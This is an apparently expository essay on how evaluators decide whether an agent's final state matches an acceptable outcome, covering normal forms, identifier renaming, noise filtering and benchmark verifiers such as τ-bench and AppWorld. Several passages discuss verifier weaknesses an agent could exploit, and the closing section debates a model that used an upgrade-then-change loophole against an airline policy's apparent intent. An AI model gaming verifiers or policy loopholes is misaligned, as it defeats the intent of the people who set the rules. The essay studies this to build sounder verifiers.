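For attackers, a difference matters if it lets them do more in one final state than in the other, not merely if they can detect it. An attacker who can read a folder could distinguish almost any two final states, if only by their timestamps, and most of those differences are harmless. De Nicola and Hennessy's theory defines equivalence using one-way comparisons, in which one process passes at least the tests that another passes. By the same kind of comparison, a final state is no worse than the reference if it allows no attack that the reference blocks.

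The evaluator also has to choose a time limit. Without one, almost no difference can be ignored, because even the small log file in run D might one day be the file that fills the disk. A reasonable limit covers the uses the task makes likely, such as the next build, tonight's backup or this year's audit. It should be longer when records must be kept longer.

Nobody can fully check the third premise by experiment, since even 20 possible commands give 3.2 million sequences of five. A test that separates two states proves that they differ, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove that they are equivalent. Some properties also can't be detected by any test of a given kind. Cerone and Hennessy (2010), in *Process behaviour*, compared tests with a logic for describing processes and worked out which parts of the logic tests can capture. In practice an evaluator relies on knowledge of how the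 programs work and uses tests to look for mistakes.

### Timestamps, file order, whitespace and logs

Most comparisons ignore modification times, which is usually right for a document that a person will read. But the build tool `make` rebuilds a program when a source file is newer than the program. If an agent restores an earlier version of a source file along with its old timestamp, the text will be correct, but `make` will leave the outdated program in place. Similarly, `rsync`, a copying tool often used for backups, by default skips a file if its size and modification time match those of the existing copy, so the backup will miss an edit that preserves both.

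These tools don't need the exact time to be the same in every run. For `make`, an evaluator can replace the timestamps with a record of whether the source is newer than the program built from it. Two runs an hour apart then match, while the run with the restored timestamp differs.

Whether file order can be ignored depends on the task. Python's function for listing a folder returns the names in arbitrary order, so a script that opens the first file it receives may open different files in two folders with identical contents. If the task is to write files to a folder and nobody has mentioned the script, the script can reasonably be considered faulty and not counted as an observer. If the task is to prepare the folder for that script, the order is part of the outcome, and an agent that knows this should name the files or change the script so that the right one opens.

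Whether whitespace matters depends on the program that reads the file:

| File type | Change in whitespace | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| JSON, a data format | Extra spaces and line breaks between items | None |
| Python | The last line of a loop loses its indentation | The line runs once after the loop, not on every pass |
| YAML, a settings format | `timeout: 30` loses its indentation under `server:` | The timeout no longer belongs to the server's settings |
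| Makefile, the instructions for `make` | Eight spaces replace the tab before a command | `make` stops with an error |

Whitespace can matter even in JSON. Spaces inside quoted text are part of the data, and a program that checks the file's hash will reject a copy with different spacing. A general instruction to "ignore whitespace" is therefore unsafe for a folder that contains several file types.

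Finally, suppose the `run.log` that run D left behind contains the password for the email program. The invoices and the summary are still correct, and every script still works, but anyone who can read the folder can now read the user's email. An ignore list that covers all files ending in `.log` would make this state count as equivalent to A, even though a file's name doesn't show whether its content is harmless. Deleting the log later may not help, because a backup or another person may already have a copy.

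### Evidence from testing web and mobile apps

Software testers have measured the effects of defining "the same state" too finely or too coarsely. Their automated tests of web applications use a crawler, a program that clicks through the application and builds a map of its pages. Ideally the map contains one state for each function, such as logging in or viewing a product. The map fills up with copies of the same page if the definition is too fine, but if it is too coarse, pages with different functions are merged into one state and some of those functions go untested.

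In *Near-Duplicate Detection in Web App Model Inference*, Yandrapally, Stocco and Mesbah (2020) studied ten ways of comparing web pages by their text, code or appearance. They collected 493,088 pairs of pages by crawling randomly chosen websites, and classified 1,000 of the pairs by hand. Of these, 441 were clones, 284 were functionally distinct and 275 were near-duplicates, which differed without offering a new function. They also crawled nine open-source applications and classified all 97,490 pairs of their pages.

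Exact comparison was far too fine, producing 1,313 states for 216 functions in the nine applications, or about six per function. The other methods calculate a distance between two pages and merge them if it is below a threshold. With one set of thresholds, tuned on the random websites, these methods kept separate an average of 81% of the distinct pairs in another sample from those sites. In the nine applications they kept only 53% separate, so they wrongly merged almost half of the distinct pairs.

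Tuning the thresholds for each application raised the maps' average F1 score from 0.24 to 0.42, where 1 means that a map has every function and no duplicates. But no threshold handled pages on which users can add more of the same element, such as another row in a table. Each new row looked like a new state, from which the crawler could add yet another row. On such applications, the map from one of the best methods started with an F1 score of 0.95 and ended at 0.45.

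The amount of change on a page is a poor guide to whether a difference matters, because a small change can add a function and a large one may add nothing. Later methods look for more meaningful differences. *Fragment-Based Test Generation For Web Apps* (Yandrapally and Mesbah, 2021) compares fragments of pages and uses no whole-page thresholds. *Neural Embeddings for Web Testing* (Kanaththage, Starace and colleagues, 2026) describes neural networks trained on labelled pairs of pages. The best network reached an F1 score of 96% at detecting near-duplicates, and the resulting tests covered 12% more code on average than those from the leading earlier techniques.

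Evaluators of agents can't simply adopt these methods, however accurate they are, because testers ignore differences in data that usually matter in an agent task. A tester treats the pages for two different phones as the same state because both display a product, but they are different outcomes for a customer who asked an agent to order one of the phones. Of the 275 near-duplicates in the hand-classified sample, 219 were of this type, with the same template and different data.

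A more transferable idea, from work on Android apps, is to use later behaviour to detect when an abstraction is too coarse. *Practical GUI Testing of Android Applications via Model Abstraction and Refinement* presents APE, a testing tool that adjusts its abstraction as it explores an app. APE starts with a coarse description of each screen. If the same action in the same abstract state leads to different next states, APE adds a detail to the description, such as an element's text or position. If the extra detail splits an earlier state into too many new ones, APE removes it.

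One example is a Google Drive list of a spreadsheet, a presentation and a text document, whose order can change. Stoat, an older tool, treats all items in the list as interchangeable, so its action "open an item" can lead to any of three different screens. Another tool, Amola, at its finest setting, records both the text and the position of each item, so it creates a new state whenever the order changes. Ten files can appear in more than 3.6 million orders. Recording only the text turns the three-file list into one state with three predictable actions, and APE can arrive at this description by itself.

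In tests on 15 widely used apps, APE found 62 distinct crashes, Google's random tester Monkey found 44, Sapienz found 40, and Stoat found 31. Stoat found the fewest despite having three hours per app, while the others had one. The abstraction may not explain the whole difference, because the tools also explore differently, and Sapienz and Stoat ran on an older version of Android.

The same check works on an agent's final states. An evaluator can take two states that a relation treats as equivalent, run the same command from each and compare the results. If the results differ in a way that a relevant observer would care about, the relation is too coarse. *Testing Updated Apps by Adapting Learned Models* (2023) applies a related idea to apps that change between versions. Its tool, CALM, searches for "backward-equivalent" states, which are new states that are still compatible with sequences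 of actions it ran before.

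## Removing incidental differences before comparison

After an evaluator has decided which differences no relevant observer could detect, a program has to remove them before comparing two states. Verifiers often make errors at this step, and these errors accounted for most of the false rejections that Ning and colleagues traced.

The usual method is to rewrite each state in a *normal form*, which is one standard way of writing it. If ~ is the equivalence relation that the evaluator has chosen, a function N computes a normal form when

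N(a) = N(b) if and only if a ~ b

An N that leaves equivalent states different can cause false rejections, and one that merges states that are not equivalent can cause false acceptances.

A normal form also saves work. Comparing every pair among 1,000 final states takes 499,500 comparisons. A program can instead convert each state to normal form once, hash the results and group the runs whose hashes match.

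### From raw files to a normal form

The program first *parses* each file, turning its text into the structure it represents, such as a table or a nested set of named values. Two JSON files that differ only in the spacing between items produce the same structure. But parsing discards anything that has no place in the structure. Most YAML parsers drop comments, so an agent that deleted a warning comment from a settings file would appear to have changed nothing. A parser that guesses data types may also read the American postcode 02134 as the number 2134.

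Next, the program drops the fields on the ignore list, such as the time when a record was last saved. The list should give each field's full location, for example `orders.updated_at`, because a rule that drops every field called `date` to remove log entry times might also remove the date of a hotel booking, which matters to the outcome.

The program then writes the remaining values in a standard way. Whether this is safe depends on what the value is for:

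| Value | Safe to standardise | Loses information |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 200 and 200.00 as totals in a summary | 1.1 and 1.10 as version numbers, which are different releases |
| Dates and times | 10:00 in Paris and 09:00 UTC, for a payment made in January | A weekly meeting at 10:00 Paris time, which moves by an hour in summer if only the UTC time remains |
| Text encoding | A letter saved as UTF-8 or UTF-16, if people open it in an editor that reads both | A data file for a program that reads only UTF-8 |
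| Accented letters | "é" as one character or as "e" plus an accent, in a customer's name | Two Linux files whose names differ only in this way |
| Line endings | Windows or Unix line endings in a note | A Linux shell script, which may not start with Windows line endings |

After that, the program renames generated identifiers, which takes more care than the other steps.

The program should convert values to a common format and rename random identifiers before it sorts the collections whose order carries no meaning. Order usually doesn't matter for the labels on a support ticket, but it does for the stops on a delivery route. Sorting too early can leave equivalent states different. Suppose one run writes the dates "5 March" and "12 March", and another writes 2026-03-05 and 2026-03-12. Sorted as text, "12 March" comes before "5 March", so the two lists will still be in different orders after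 the program converts the dates. Sorting by random identifiers before renaming them causes the same problem.

Finally, the program compares the normal forms or their hashes. Keeping the original snapshot as well makes it easy to correct a mistake in the ignore list without running the agent again.

### Row order and duplicates

A database query that doesn't specify an order may return its rows in any order. The right comparison is then between *multisets*, collections in which order does not count but the number of copies does. Two results R and S are the same multiset if every row appears equally often in both:

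count of r in R = count of r in S, for every row r

Suppose a query for this week's payments should return (Alder, 50), (Alder, 50) and (Birch, 70), because Alder received two equal payments. If an agent's query removes duplicates, it returns (Alder, 50) and (Birch, 70), and the total falls from 170 to 120. A set comparison ignores duplicates, so it would accept this wrong result. A program can instead compare the results as multisets, which count duplicates, by sorting both with their duplicates intact and checking them row by row.

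If the task asks for an order, that order is part of the outcome, but it may leave ties open. If payments to Alder and Cedar are both €50, "sort by amount" allows either to come first. The verifier should check that the two results are the same multiset of rows and that their amounts appear in the same sequence. It should require tied rows to be in the same positions only if the task says how to break ties.

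Ties also matter when a query limits how many rows it returns. If a user asks for the single smallest payment and two suppliers tie for it, either supplier's row is a correct answer. No normal form should merge the two answers, because they name different suppliers.

### A published normal form for JSON

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define a normal form for JSON, also known as RFC 8785. They designed it for hashing and digital signatures, where two computers must produce the same bytes from the same data. To apply the scheme, a program:

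1. removes the whitespace between items;
2. writes numbers and text as JavaScript does;
3. sorts the named properties of every object, including objects inside other objects;
4. encodes the result as UTF-8.

For example, it turns

`{ "total": 310.50, "supplier": "Birch", "items": ["lamp", "desk"] }`

into

`{"items":["lamp","desk"],"supplier":"Birch","total":310.5}`

The properties are now in alphabetical order, but the lamp still comes before the desk in `items`. The scheme forbids changing the order of an array because JSON arrays are ordered. An evaluator who knows that the order of `items` doesn't matter has to sort the array in a separate step.

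The scheme represents numbers as double-precision values, which hold only about 16 significant digits. In one of its examples, 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. A program that reads 9007199254740993 in this format gets 9007199254740992, so two records with consecutive 16-digit numbers as identifiers could end up with the same identifier. Rundgren and colleagues therefore require programs to store longer or more precise numbers as text.

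Text has the opposite problem, because the scheme preserves it as written. The amounts "310.50" and "310.5" remain different, and so do the times 2019-01-28T07:45:10Z and 2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z, although both times refer to the same moment. The two ways of storing "é" also remain different. This is sensible for signatures, but an evaluator has to standardise such values before applying the scheme.

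### Runs B and C of the invoice task

In the invoice example, run B wrote Birch's row above Alder's in `summary.csv`, and run C put extra spaces after the commas. The instruction asks for "the total per supplier" and specifies no order, so the rows form a multiset. After parsing and sorting, A and B both become

(Alder, 200.00), (Birch, 310.50)

B therefore reached the same outcome as A.

Whether C's normal form matches A's depends on the parser. Python's standard CSV reader keeps the extra spaces by default, so the two match only if the programmer turns on the `skipinitialspace` option.

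It is best to parse a file the way its expected reader would. The instruction mentions no script that will import the summary, and a person who opens either file sees the same suppliers and totals, so C also reached the same outcome as A. If the instruction named a script, the verifier should use that script's parser, and C might fail. Besides altering a column name, the spaces can change how a row is split. By default, Python's reader splits `Alder, "1,200.00"` into three fields instead of two, because it recognises an opening quotation mark only at the start of a field.

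If the program also removes the header line and standardises amounts and line endings, all sixteen ways of writing the summary have the same normal form. Treating them as the same outcome is safe if a person will read the summary, but not if a script needs the header.

### Renaming generated identifiers

Many applications give each new record a random identifier, so two correct runs will almost never produce the same identifiers. Suppose an agent has to create two orders in a shop's database, one for two lamps and a desk going to Oslo and one for four chairs going to Bergen. Each order and line item gets its own identifier, and each line item also contains its order's identifier.

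| Record | Run P | Run Q | Run R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to Oslo | k7 | x3 | h1 |
| Order to Bergen | p2 | m8 | w6 |
| 2 lamps | a1, in order k7 | t5, in order x3 | e2, in order h1 |
| 1 desk | a9, in order k7 | r6, in order x3 | f7, in order w6 |
| 4 chairs | c4, in order p2 | q0, in order m8 | g5, in order w6 |

P and Q are the same outcome even though they share no identifiers. Replacing k7 with x3, p2 with m8, a1 with t5, a9 with r6 and c4 with q0 everywhere in P gives Q, including the links between items and orders.

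No such replacement turns P into R, because the Oslo address requires k7 to become h1, but the desk's link requires k7 to become w6. In R, the desk will go to Bergen.

A verifier that deleted all the identifiers would miss this error. All three runs would then consist of an order to Oslo, an order to Bergen, two lamps, a desk and four chairs, with no record of which items belong to which order.

The replacement also has to be *one-to-one*, meaning that different identifiers must stay different. Otherwise a state with two orders that differ only in their identifiers could match a state with one order, even if the customer needed two deliveries.

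The program should rename only identifiers that the environment generated during the run. If customer 17 already existed in the initial state, that number has to stay fixed, or an order for customer 17 might match an order for customer 18. The program also has to rename every copy of an identifier, including one in the text of an email, such as "your order k7 is on its way". Some generated numbers are meaningful. For example, if accounting rules require consecutive invoice numbers, renaming them would hide a gap.

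### How a standard algorithm assigns the new names

The Resource Description Framework (RDF), which stores facts as short statements such as "this item is in that order", has a web standard for this kind of renaming. An RDF record without a permanent name is called a *blank node*, and its label is arbitrary. Hogan (2017) explains in *Canonical Forms for Isomorphic and Equivalent RDF* that relabelling blank nodes one-to-one changes neither the structure of the data nor its meaning.

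Herman and Hogan (2023), in *RDF Dataset Canonicalization and Hash Working Group*, require two datasets to have the same normal form if and only if they are *isomorphic*, meaning that some one-to-one relabelling of blank nodes turns one into the other. They warn against comparing RDF canonicalisation, which works on the data itself, with the JSON scheme, which transforms a document's text.

The algorithm in Longley (2024), in *RDF Dataset Canonicalization*, replaces arbitrary labels with new ones derived from each node's surroundings:

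1. For each blank node, the program collects every statement that mentions it. It writes `a` for the node itself and `z` for any other blank node, then sorts and hashes the statements.
2. Nodes with a unique hash receive the labels `c14n0`, `c14n1` and so on, in the order of their hashes.
3. For nodes that share a hash, the program follows the links outward through other blank nodes, writes each possible path as text and chooses the shortest. It hashes that path and uses the new hashes to put the nodes in order.
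4. The program writes out all the statements with the new labels and sorts them.

In run P, the statements about the Oslo order become "a ships to Oslo" once and "z is in a" twice. The Bergen order has a different address and only one item, and the three line items have different products, so all five hashes differ and the program can skip the third step. Run Q produces the same five hashes, so it gets the same labels and its text is identical to P's. In run R, the desk carries the Bergen order's label, and the text differs from P's.

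If both orders went to Oslo, one with a lamp and one with a desk, their first hashes would match. Following the links would distinguish them, because one order links to the lamp and the other to the desk. If both contained only a lamp, they would be interchangeable, and the program could give either one the first label.

The normal form reliably shows whether two datasets match, but it isn't always a good guide to what changed. Moving the desk changes the hashes of both orders in R, so they may receive different labels from those in P. Many lines could then differ because of one wrong link. Longley warns that a comparison can suggest more changes than there are. To explain a failure, an evaluator should first match records by their contents.

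Longley's algorithm also leaves ordinary values unchanged, so "01" and "1" remain different even when both are marked as whole numbers. The program has to standardise values before it assigns labels.

### Why the general problem is hard

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by lines, called edges. The graph isomorphism problem, as Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026), in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, put it, is whether two graphs differ only in the names of their vertices. Formally, the task is to find a one-to-one map π from the vertices of one graph to those of the other such that

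u and v are joined in the first graph if and only if π(u) and π(v) are joined in the second

Matching two databases under a renaming of identifiers is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic. Any graph can be written as a database in which each vertex is a record containing only a random identifier and each edge is a link between two records. Two such databases match exactly when their graphs are isomorphic.

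Trying every renaming is impractical even for small databases, since 20 records of the same type can be renamed in about 2.4 quintillion ways. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the number of vertices, n. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz proved a running-time bound of n^(c·log n), for some constant c, so the power grows slowly with n. Computing a normal form is a separate task, for which László Babai has found an algorithm with a somewhat similar bound.

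Ordinary data rarely approaches the worst case. Software such as nauty has long made graph isomorphism easy in practice, according to *On the average-case complexity landscape for Tensor-Isomorphism-complete problems over finite fields* (2026). *Finding Graph Isomorphisms in Heated Spaces in Almost No Time* (2026) lists several types of graph for which polynomial-time algorithms exist, including trees, whose branches never rejoin. An order with its line items is a tree. Most records also contain names, amounts or dates that immediately distinguish them. The difficult cases have many records with identical contents and very regular links.

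Such cases can still arise by accident or on purpose. Longley describes "poisoned" datasets, which an attacker builds to keep the algorithm running for a very long time. Longley requires software to stop early with an error. An agent could leave a similar state by creating hundreds of empty, interlinked records in a loop. When a verifier stops early, it should return "unknown", because running out of time doesn't show that two states differ.

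### Preventing variation at its source

An evaluator can also try to prevent incidental differences instead of removing them after a run. The environment can set its clock to the same starting time in every run, list folders alphabetically and give its random number generator a fixed *seed*, a starting value that makes it produce the same sequence each time. If nothing else varies, two runs that take the same actions will end in identical states.

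Software developers use this approach for *reproducible builds*. A build turns source code into a finished program, and it is reproducible if anyone who repeats it gets exactly the same bytes. Dietrich, White and colleagues (2024) explain in *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds* that this helps security because, if two independent builds have the same hash, an attacker would have had to compromise both to go unnoticed.

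Different organisations find it hard to build byte-identical packages, even from equivalent source code. Dietrich and colleagues compared 14,156 pairs of Java packages from sources that included Google, Oracle and Red Hat, where both packages in each pair came from equivalent source code. To establish that equivalence, they had to put even the source files into a kind of normal form, because the files could differ in comments, formatting or the build times that some code generators insert.

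In 3,750 pairs (26.49%), at least one compiled file differed between the two packages. Compilers, and even versions of the same compiler, optimise code in different ways. Using looser levels of equivalence instead of comparing bytes reduced the share of pairs that still differed to 13.65% in some cases, so about half of the mismatches were harmless by that standard. But a looser standard can also wrongly treat different files as equivalent, a risk that *DALEQ* (2025), a follow-up, discusses. In a security check, such an error could hide a backdoor.

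A fixed seed is less useful for agents than for compilers, because agents choose their own actions. Suppose the shop's generator always produces k7 and then p2. The Oslo order gets k7 if the agent creates it first, but p2 if the agent creates the Bergen order first. Either sequence completes the task correctly, so the evaluator still has to rename the identifiers.

Removing variation can also hide faults. Dietrich and colleagues point out that closely copying a build environment may also copy its vulnerabilities, whereas using a different compiler could expose a backdoor that a compromised one inserted. Similarly, if every test of an agent runs on 5 March, nobody will find out that it mishandles the end of the month. Freezing the clock can also break tools that compare modification times, such as `make`, but starting the clock at a fixed time and letting it run normally avoids this.

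### Learning the noise from repeated runs

Fixed settings and written rules both depend on someone knowing where the variation comes from. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015), a tool for testing new versions of web services, instead estimates the variation from repeated runs. It sends each request to three copies of a service, a *candidate* running the new code and a *primary* and a *secondary* both running the old code. Any difference between the primary and the secondary must be noise, such as a timestamp or a random value, because they run the same code.

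One request is not enough to identify noise. If a response contains a random true-or-false value, the primary and secondary will match half the time, and in half of those cases the candidate will differ from both. Checking requests one at a time would therefore raise a false alarm 25% of the time. Diffy instead counts differences over all requests. If the primary differs from the candidate about as often as from the secondary, Diffy ignores the difference.

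Airbnb also uses Diffy, according to Microsoft's *Shadow Testing*, and a talk at QCon San Francisco described a similar Netflix framework that replays pairs of identical requests against two versions of a service. Someone evaluating agents can similarly run the task author's solution several times from the same initial state and look at what varies. This may reveal a session code or a cache file that nobody thought to put on the ignore list.

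Diffy can treat a rare fault as noise. Suppose a timing error in the shop's old code leaves the discount off 2% of orders. If the failures are independent, the primary and the secondary will disagree about the price in 3.92% of requests, which is how often exactly one of them fails. If the new code has the same error, the candidate and the primary will disagree equally often. Diffy will then ignore the difference, although some customers are paying too much.

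A new fault can also go unnoticed in a field that already varies. If estimated delivery dates differ between the primary and the secondary in 30% of requests, and the new code gives one order in 1,000 an impossible date, the disagreement rate rises only to about 30.07%. According to the talk, the Netflix framework's filters effectively reduced noise to zero, but that figure doesn't show whether they also removed real faults.

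A simpler filter, which ignores every field that has ever differed between runs of the reference solution, gets worse with more runs. A fault that affects 1% of runs has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs. Once it has appeared, the filter ignores the affected field, and an agent could write anything there without failing. With fewer runs, the filter will miss sources of harmless variation and reject correct work.

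Learned filters are therefore better at suggesting fields for a person to review than at deciding what to ignore. If the person finds that a field varies for a good reason, the verifier can often still check that its value falls within limits. For example, a creation time should fall between the start and end of the run, and an estimated delivery date should not be earlier than the order date.

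## Writing down several acceptable outcomes

A normal form can't help when a task has several acceptable outcomes, such as the two flights to Lisbon. The task author then has to describe the whole acceptable set, and the description can take five forms:

- one reference state that every correct run must match;
- a list of reference states, of which a correct run must match one;
- conditions that the final state has to meet;
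- executable tests, which are programs that inspect the final state or run something the agent built;
- a language model that judges whether the outcome is equivalent to what the author wanted.

### The invoice task in four forms

For the invoice task, the single reference state is run A's final state, sA. The verifier computes both normal forms and passes a run if

N(sT) = N(sA)

A, B and C pass, and E, F, G and H fail. D also fails because of its log file, unless the author puts `run.log` on the ignore list. This form takes very little extra work, since the author needs a working solution anyway to show that the task is possible.

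With a list of reference states r1 to rk, a run passes if

N(sT) ∈ {N(r1), …, N(rk)}

The author could add a state with supplier subfolders, and then G would pass. But each independent choice multiplies the number of states to list. If `summary.csv` may also go in `archive/2026-03`, the list needs four states, and ten choices with two options each would need 1,024. A list is practical for two acceptable flights, but not for a report that the agent can lay out however it likes.

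Conditions describe the acceptable states without listing them. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, a benchmark of office software tasks, write them as statements about the state diff. Each statement gives a type of change, a kind of record, the properties the record must have and the expected number of such changes. In that format, the invoice task could look like this:

| Change | Item | Properties | Number |
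|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | File | A March invoice in `inbox` | 3 |
| Added | File | Anywhere inside `archive/2026-03`, one copy of each March invoice | 3 |
| Added | File | `summary.csv` in the top folder, with the rows (Alder, 200.00) and (Birch, 310.50) in either order | 1 |
| Deleted | File | Any other file | 0 |
| Changed | File | Any file | 0 |
| Added | Sent email | Any | 0 |

D now passes too, because no condition rules out extra files in the top folder. The risk with this form is that the author may forget a condition or word one loosely. If the second row required only three files that each match some March invoice, an agent could pass by archiving three copies of the same invoice.

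An executable test can work out the right answer from the initial state. In the following sketch, `before` and `after` are the two snapshots, and `same_contents` checks that two groups of files have the same contents, whatever their paths:

```python
inbox = before.files("inbox")
march = [f for f in inbox if invoice_month(f) == "2026-03"]
others = [f for f in inbox if f not in march]

assert same_contents(after.files("archive/2026-03", subfolders=True), march)
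assert same_contents(after.files("inbox"), others)
assert read_summary(after, "summary.csv") == totals_by_supplier(march)
assert after.sent_email == before.sent_email
```

This program would still work if the inbox also held a March invoice from Cedar, but the table of conditions would need new counts and a new total, and the reference state would need a new solution. The drawback is that the program depends on more code. If `invoice_month` misreads a date, the program will give wrong verdicts that a total written by hand would have avoided.

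Tests can also run what the agent made. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that generates verifiers, describes a task in which an agent writes a program to locate damage on a plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment contains a placeholder program that always returns the centre of the plate. A verifier written by the coding agent OpenCode checked only that the answer was a point on the plate, so it passed the untouched placeholder. The verifier from Veritas added artificial damage signals at three known points and required the program to locate each one to within 3 cm. The placeholder failed because each point was 5.7 cm from the centre. The reference solution and three correct variants of it passed.

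| Form | Runs that pass | What it costs the author |
|---|---|---|
| One reference state | A, B, C | One solution, and an instruction that allows only one outcome |
| List of states | A, B, C, G | One solution for each acceptable outcome |
| Conditions | A, B, C, D, G | Thinking of everything that must or must not change |
| Executable tests | A, B, C, D, G | The same, plus code that may contain bugs |

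### Runs E and G

Run E copied the invoices instead of moving them, and it fails all four specifications. Its archive and summary are correct, but the outcome is unacceptable because the instruction was to "move" the invoices. A person who treats the inbox as a list of pending work would find three invoices still there and might pay them twice. That risk remains even though copying is arguably safer, since nothing is lost and the user can delete the originals.

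Run G put the invoices in subfolders for each supplier. The instruction was to put them in `archive/2026-03`, and they are all inside it. The archive started empty, so there was no existing layout to follow, and the task mentions no script that needs exact paths. G is acceptable, but it is a different outcome from A because anyone looking for an invoice has to look in a different place. If the archive had already held the February invoices in a single folder without subfolders, that would have been evidence that the user wanted this layout, and the author could reasonably have required it for March.

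In the table of conditions, G is accepted only because the condition includes the words "anywhere inside". An author who didn't think about subfolders might have written "directly in", which would have rejected a correct run.

Adding conditions can make a verifier worse. Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent write verifiers for 58 tasks from τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark, without showing it the solutions. They gave it nine principles, one of which was to make each check as loose as possible while still telling correct runs from wrong ones. The verifiers scored 0.787 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the benchmark's own verdicts and 0 is chance agreement. Without the principles, they scored 0.250 because the agent wrote more checks and the verifiers rejected more correct runs. The researchers ran each configuration only once, but the drop is far larger than the differences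 of up to 0.083 they saw when they repeated two other configurations.

### A single reference state in τ-bench

τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024, is a widely used benchmark built on single reference states. The agent plays a customer service worker for a shop or an airline and changes a database through tools, following a written policy. A second language model plays the customer. The task author writes down the correct tool calls, and the reference state is, in the words of *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), "induced by a gold tool-call sequence". After the conversation, the verifier:

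1. hashes the database that the agent left;
2. loads a fresh copy of the initial database;
3. replays the author's tool calls on the copy;
4. hashes the result and compares the two hashes;
5. checks whether the agent's messages contained any information that the customer needed, such as a price.

The agent doesn't have to make the same calls as the author. It can look up records in any order, or more records than it needs, as long as it leaves the database in the same final state. Replaying the author's calls also saves work when the developers edit the initial database, because the reference state changes with it. But a bug in a tool affects both databases equally, so comparing them won't reveal it.

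The databases can match exactly because the environment removes most incidental variation. The airline's clock always shows 15:00 on 15 May 2024. An agent's first reservation gets the identifier HATHAT, and the next one gets HATHAU. As with the shop's orders, an agent that makes two correct bookings in the opposite order will swap their identifiers, and here it will fail.

Because only one outcome can pass, the instruction has to rule out all the others. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, explains that carefully written instructions for the simulated customer help to ensure "a single, solvable path". In one airline task, the customer, Mia Kim, asks for a basic economy return ticket between New York and the West Coast, with direct flights and the lowest fare. She also wants to pay with her smaller gift card first, decline insurance and use her full free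 baggage allowance. A real customer might not mention many of these preferences, but each one fixes a field in the reservation that could otherwise vary.

Even so, the instruction doesn't contain the whole answer. The number of bags comes from the airline's policy, which gives a silver member like Kim one free bag per passenger in basic economy. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code wrote a verifier for this task without seeing the policy. The verifier allowed no free bags in basic economy, so it rejected a correct booking.

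Writing instructions this way relies partly on the simulated customer to pass on every preference accurately. Barres and colleagues found a 40% error rate for the simulated customers in the retail tasks, including 12% with critical errors. If the customer forgets to decline insurance, an agent can handle the conversation properly and still leave the database in the wrong state.

The author's solution can also be wrong. Princeton HAL, which publishes rankings of agents, keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in its *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. It removed the others for problems such as wrong passenger details in the answer, solutions that broke the airline's policy and ambiguous instructions. Some of these faults would affect any form of specification, but if the only reference state is wrong, the verifier fails every correct run.

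Developers still use the method because it is simple and gives the same verdict every time. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), the agent builds a form for the customer to fill in and then acts on the answers. The benchmark has up to 1,000 tasks in ten domains, and its verifier requires an exact match with the final database.

### Whether τ-bench misses unrelated changes

The original τ-bench detects changes to unrelated records. The replay produces a complete database, including the records that should stay the same, and the hash covers all of it. If an agent books the right flight but also changes another customer's address, the hashes will differ and the run will fail. Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench "checks only the target state" and not whether the agent also changed unrelated records, which is wrong for the original benchmark.

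A test by Zhang and colleagues shows how much such a comparison can cover. In a banking task from the current version of τ²-bench, a customer asks about a rebate on her card's annual fee. They took a successful run and removed the one call that recorded the identity check. The official verifier rejected the edited run, although the rest was unchanged, including the card application it left in the database.

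The criticism does apply to the telecom tasks that Barres and colleagues added in τ²-bench. In these tasks the customer can act too, for example by turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone. Each task combines small faults. Each fault has functions that create it, such as `set_airplane_mode(True)`, functions that fix it, such as `toggle_airplane_mode()`, and assertions that check the result, such as `assert_service_status("connected")`. They built 2,285 tasks this way and selected 114 for the benchmark. A program confirmed that each task stays unsolved until every solution function has run.

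Only the assertions decide whether a telecom run passes, so the agent and the customer can fix the phone in a way the author didn't foresee. But an agent could also cancel another customer's plan along the way and still pass, unless an assertion covers that plan. The other part of τ²-bench compares whole databases, so it catches unrelated changes like this but tends to reject valid alternative solutions.

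### AppWorld's tests

AppWorld (2024) has 750 tasks in nine simulated everyday apps, including email, music and payments. Its verifiers compare the databases before and after a run and test the differences, rather than requiring the final database to match a reference. Some tests check for the required changes, and others check for unrequested ones.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a roommate €40 for the electricity bill. Tests in this style can require exactly one new payment, to the right person and for the right amount, and leave open which bank card the agent uses and what it writes in the payment note. With a single reference state, the instruction would have to specify the card and the exact wording of the note, which would make the request less natural and remove a decision the agent could have made itself.

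The tests are also harder to write, because the author has to decide whether each field may vary. For example, if the user has a card reserved for business expenses, a test that allows any card will pass an agent that used the wrong one.

Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, cite AppWorld as an example of how much work such benchmarks can take. Building it took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code, about 60,000 of them for the simulated environment. A benchmark with equally detailed apps would need most of that environment whatever form its specifications took, so the tests account for only part of the work.

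### The airline customer who upgraded first

One hard case for any of these forms is the Opus 4.5 run that τ²-bench marked as a failure but Anthropic described as a better solution than the designers had in mind. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025), the customer had a basic economy ticket and needed to travel two days later. The airline's policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, and the correct outcome in τ²-bench is for the agent to refuse. But the policy also lets passengers in any class change cabin, and lets passengers in the other classes change flights. Opus 4.5 worked out that it could upgrade the customer first and then change the flights.

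Anthropic calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)". The case for accepting it is that the policy explicitly allows each step, and the policy is all the agent knows about what the airline wants. The customer also pays for the upgrade and ends up with a ticket type that allows changes. If the airline restricts basic economy to charge more for flexibility, the customer has paid that higher price.

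The case against allowing this is that the restriction becomes almost meaningless if any passenger can get around it in two steps. The airline may also have other reasons for the restriction, such as knowing early which seats will be full, and a late upgrade fee doesn't help with that. Anthropic's system card for the model describes the behaviour as exploiting a loophole against the apparent intent of the policy. The agent can also move the customer back to basic economy after changing the flights. The customer then has a cheap ticket for a different flight, which the policy was meant to prevent.

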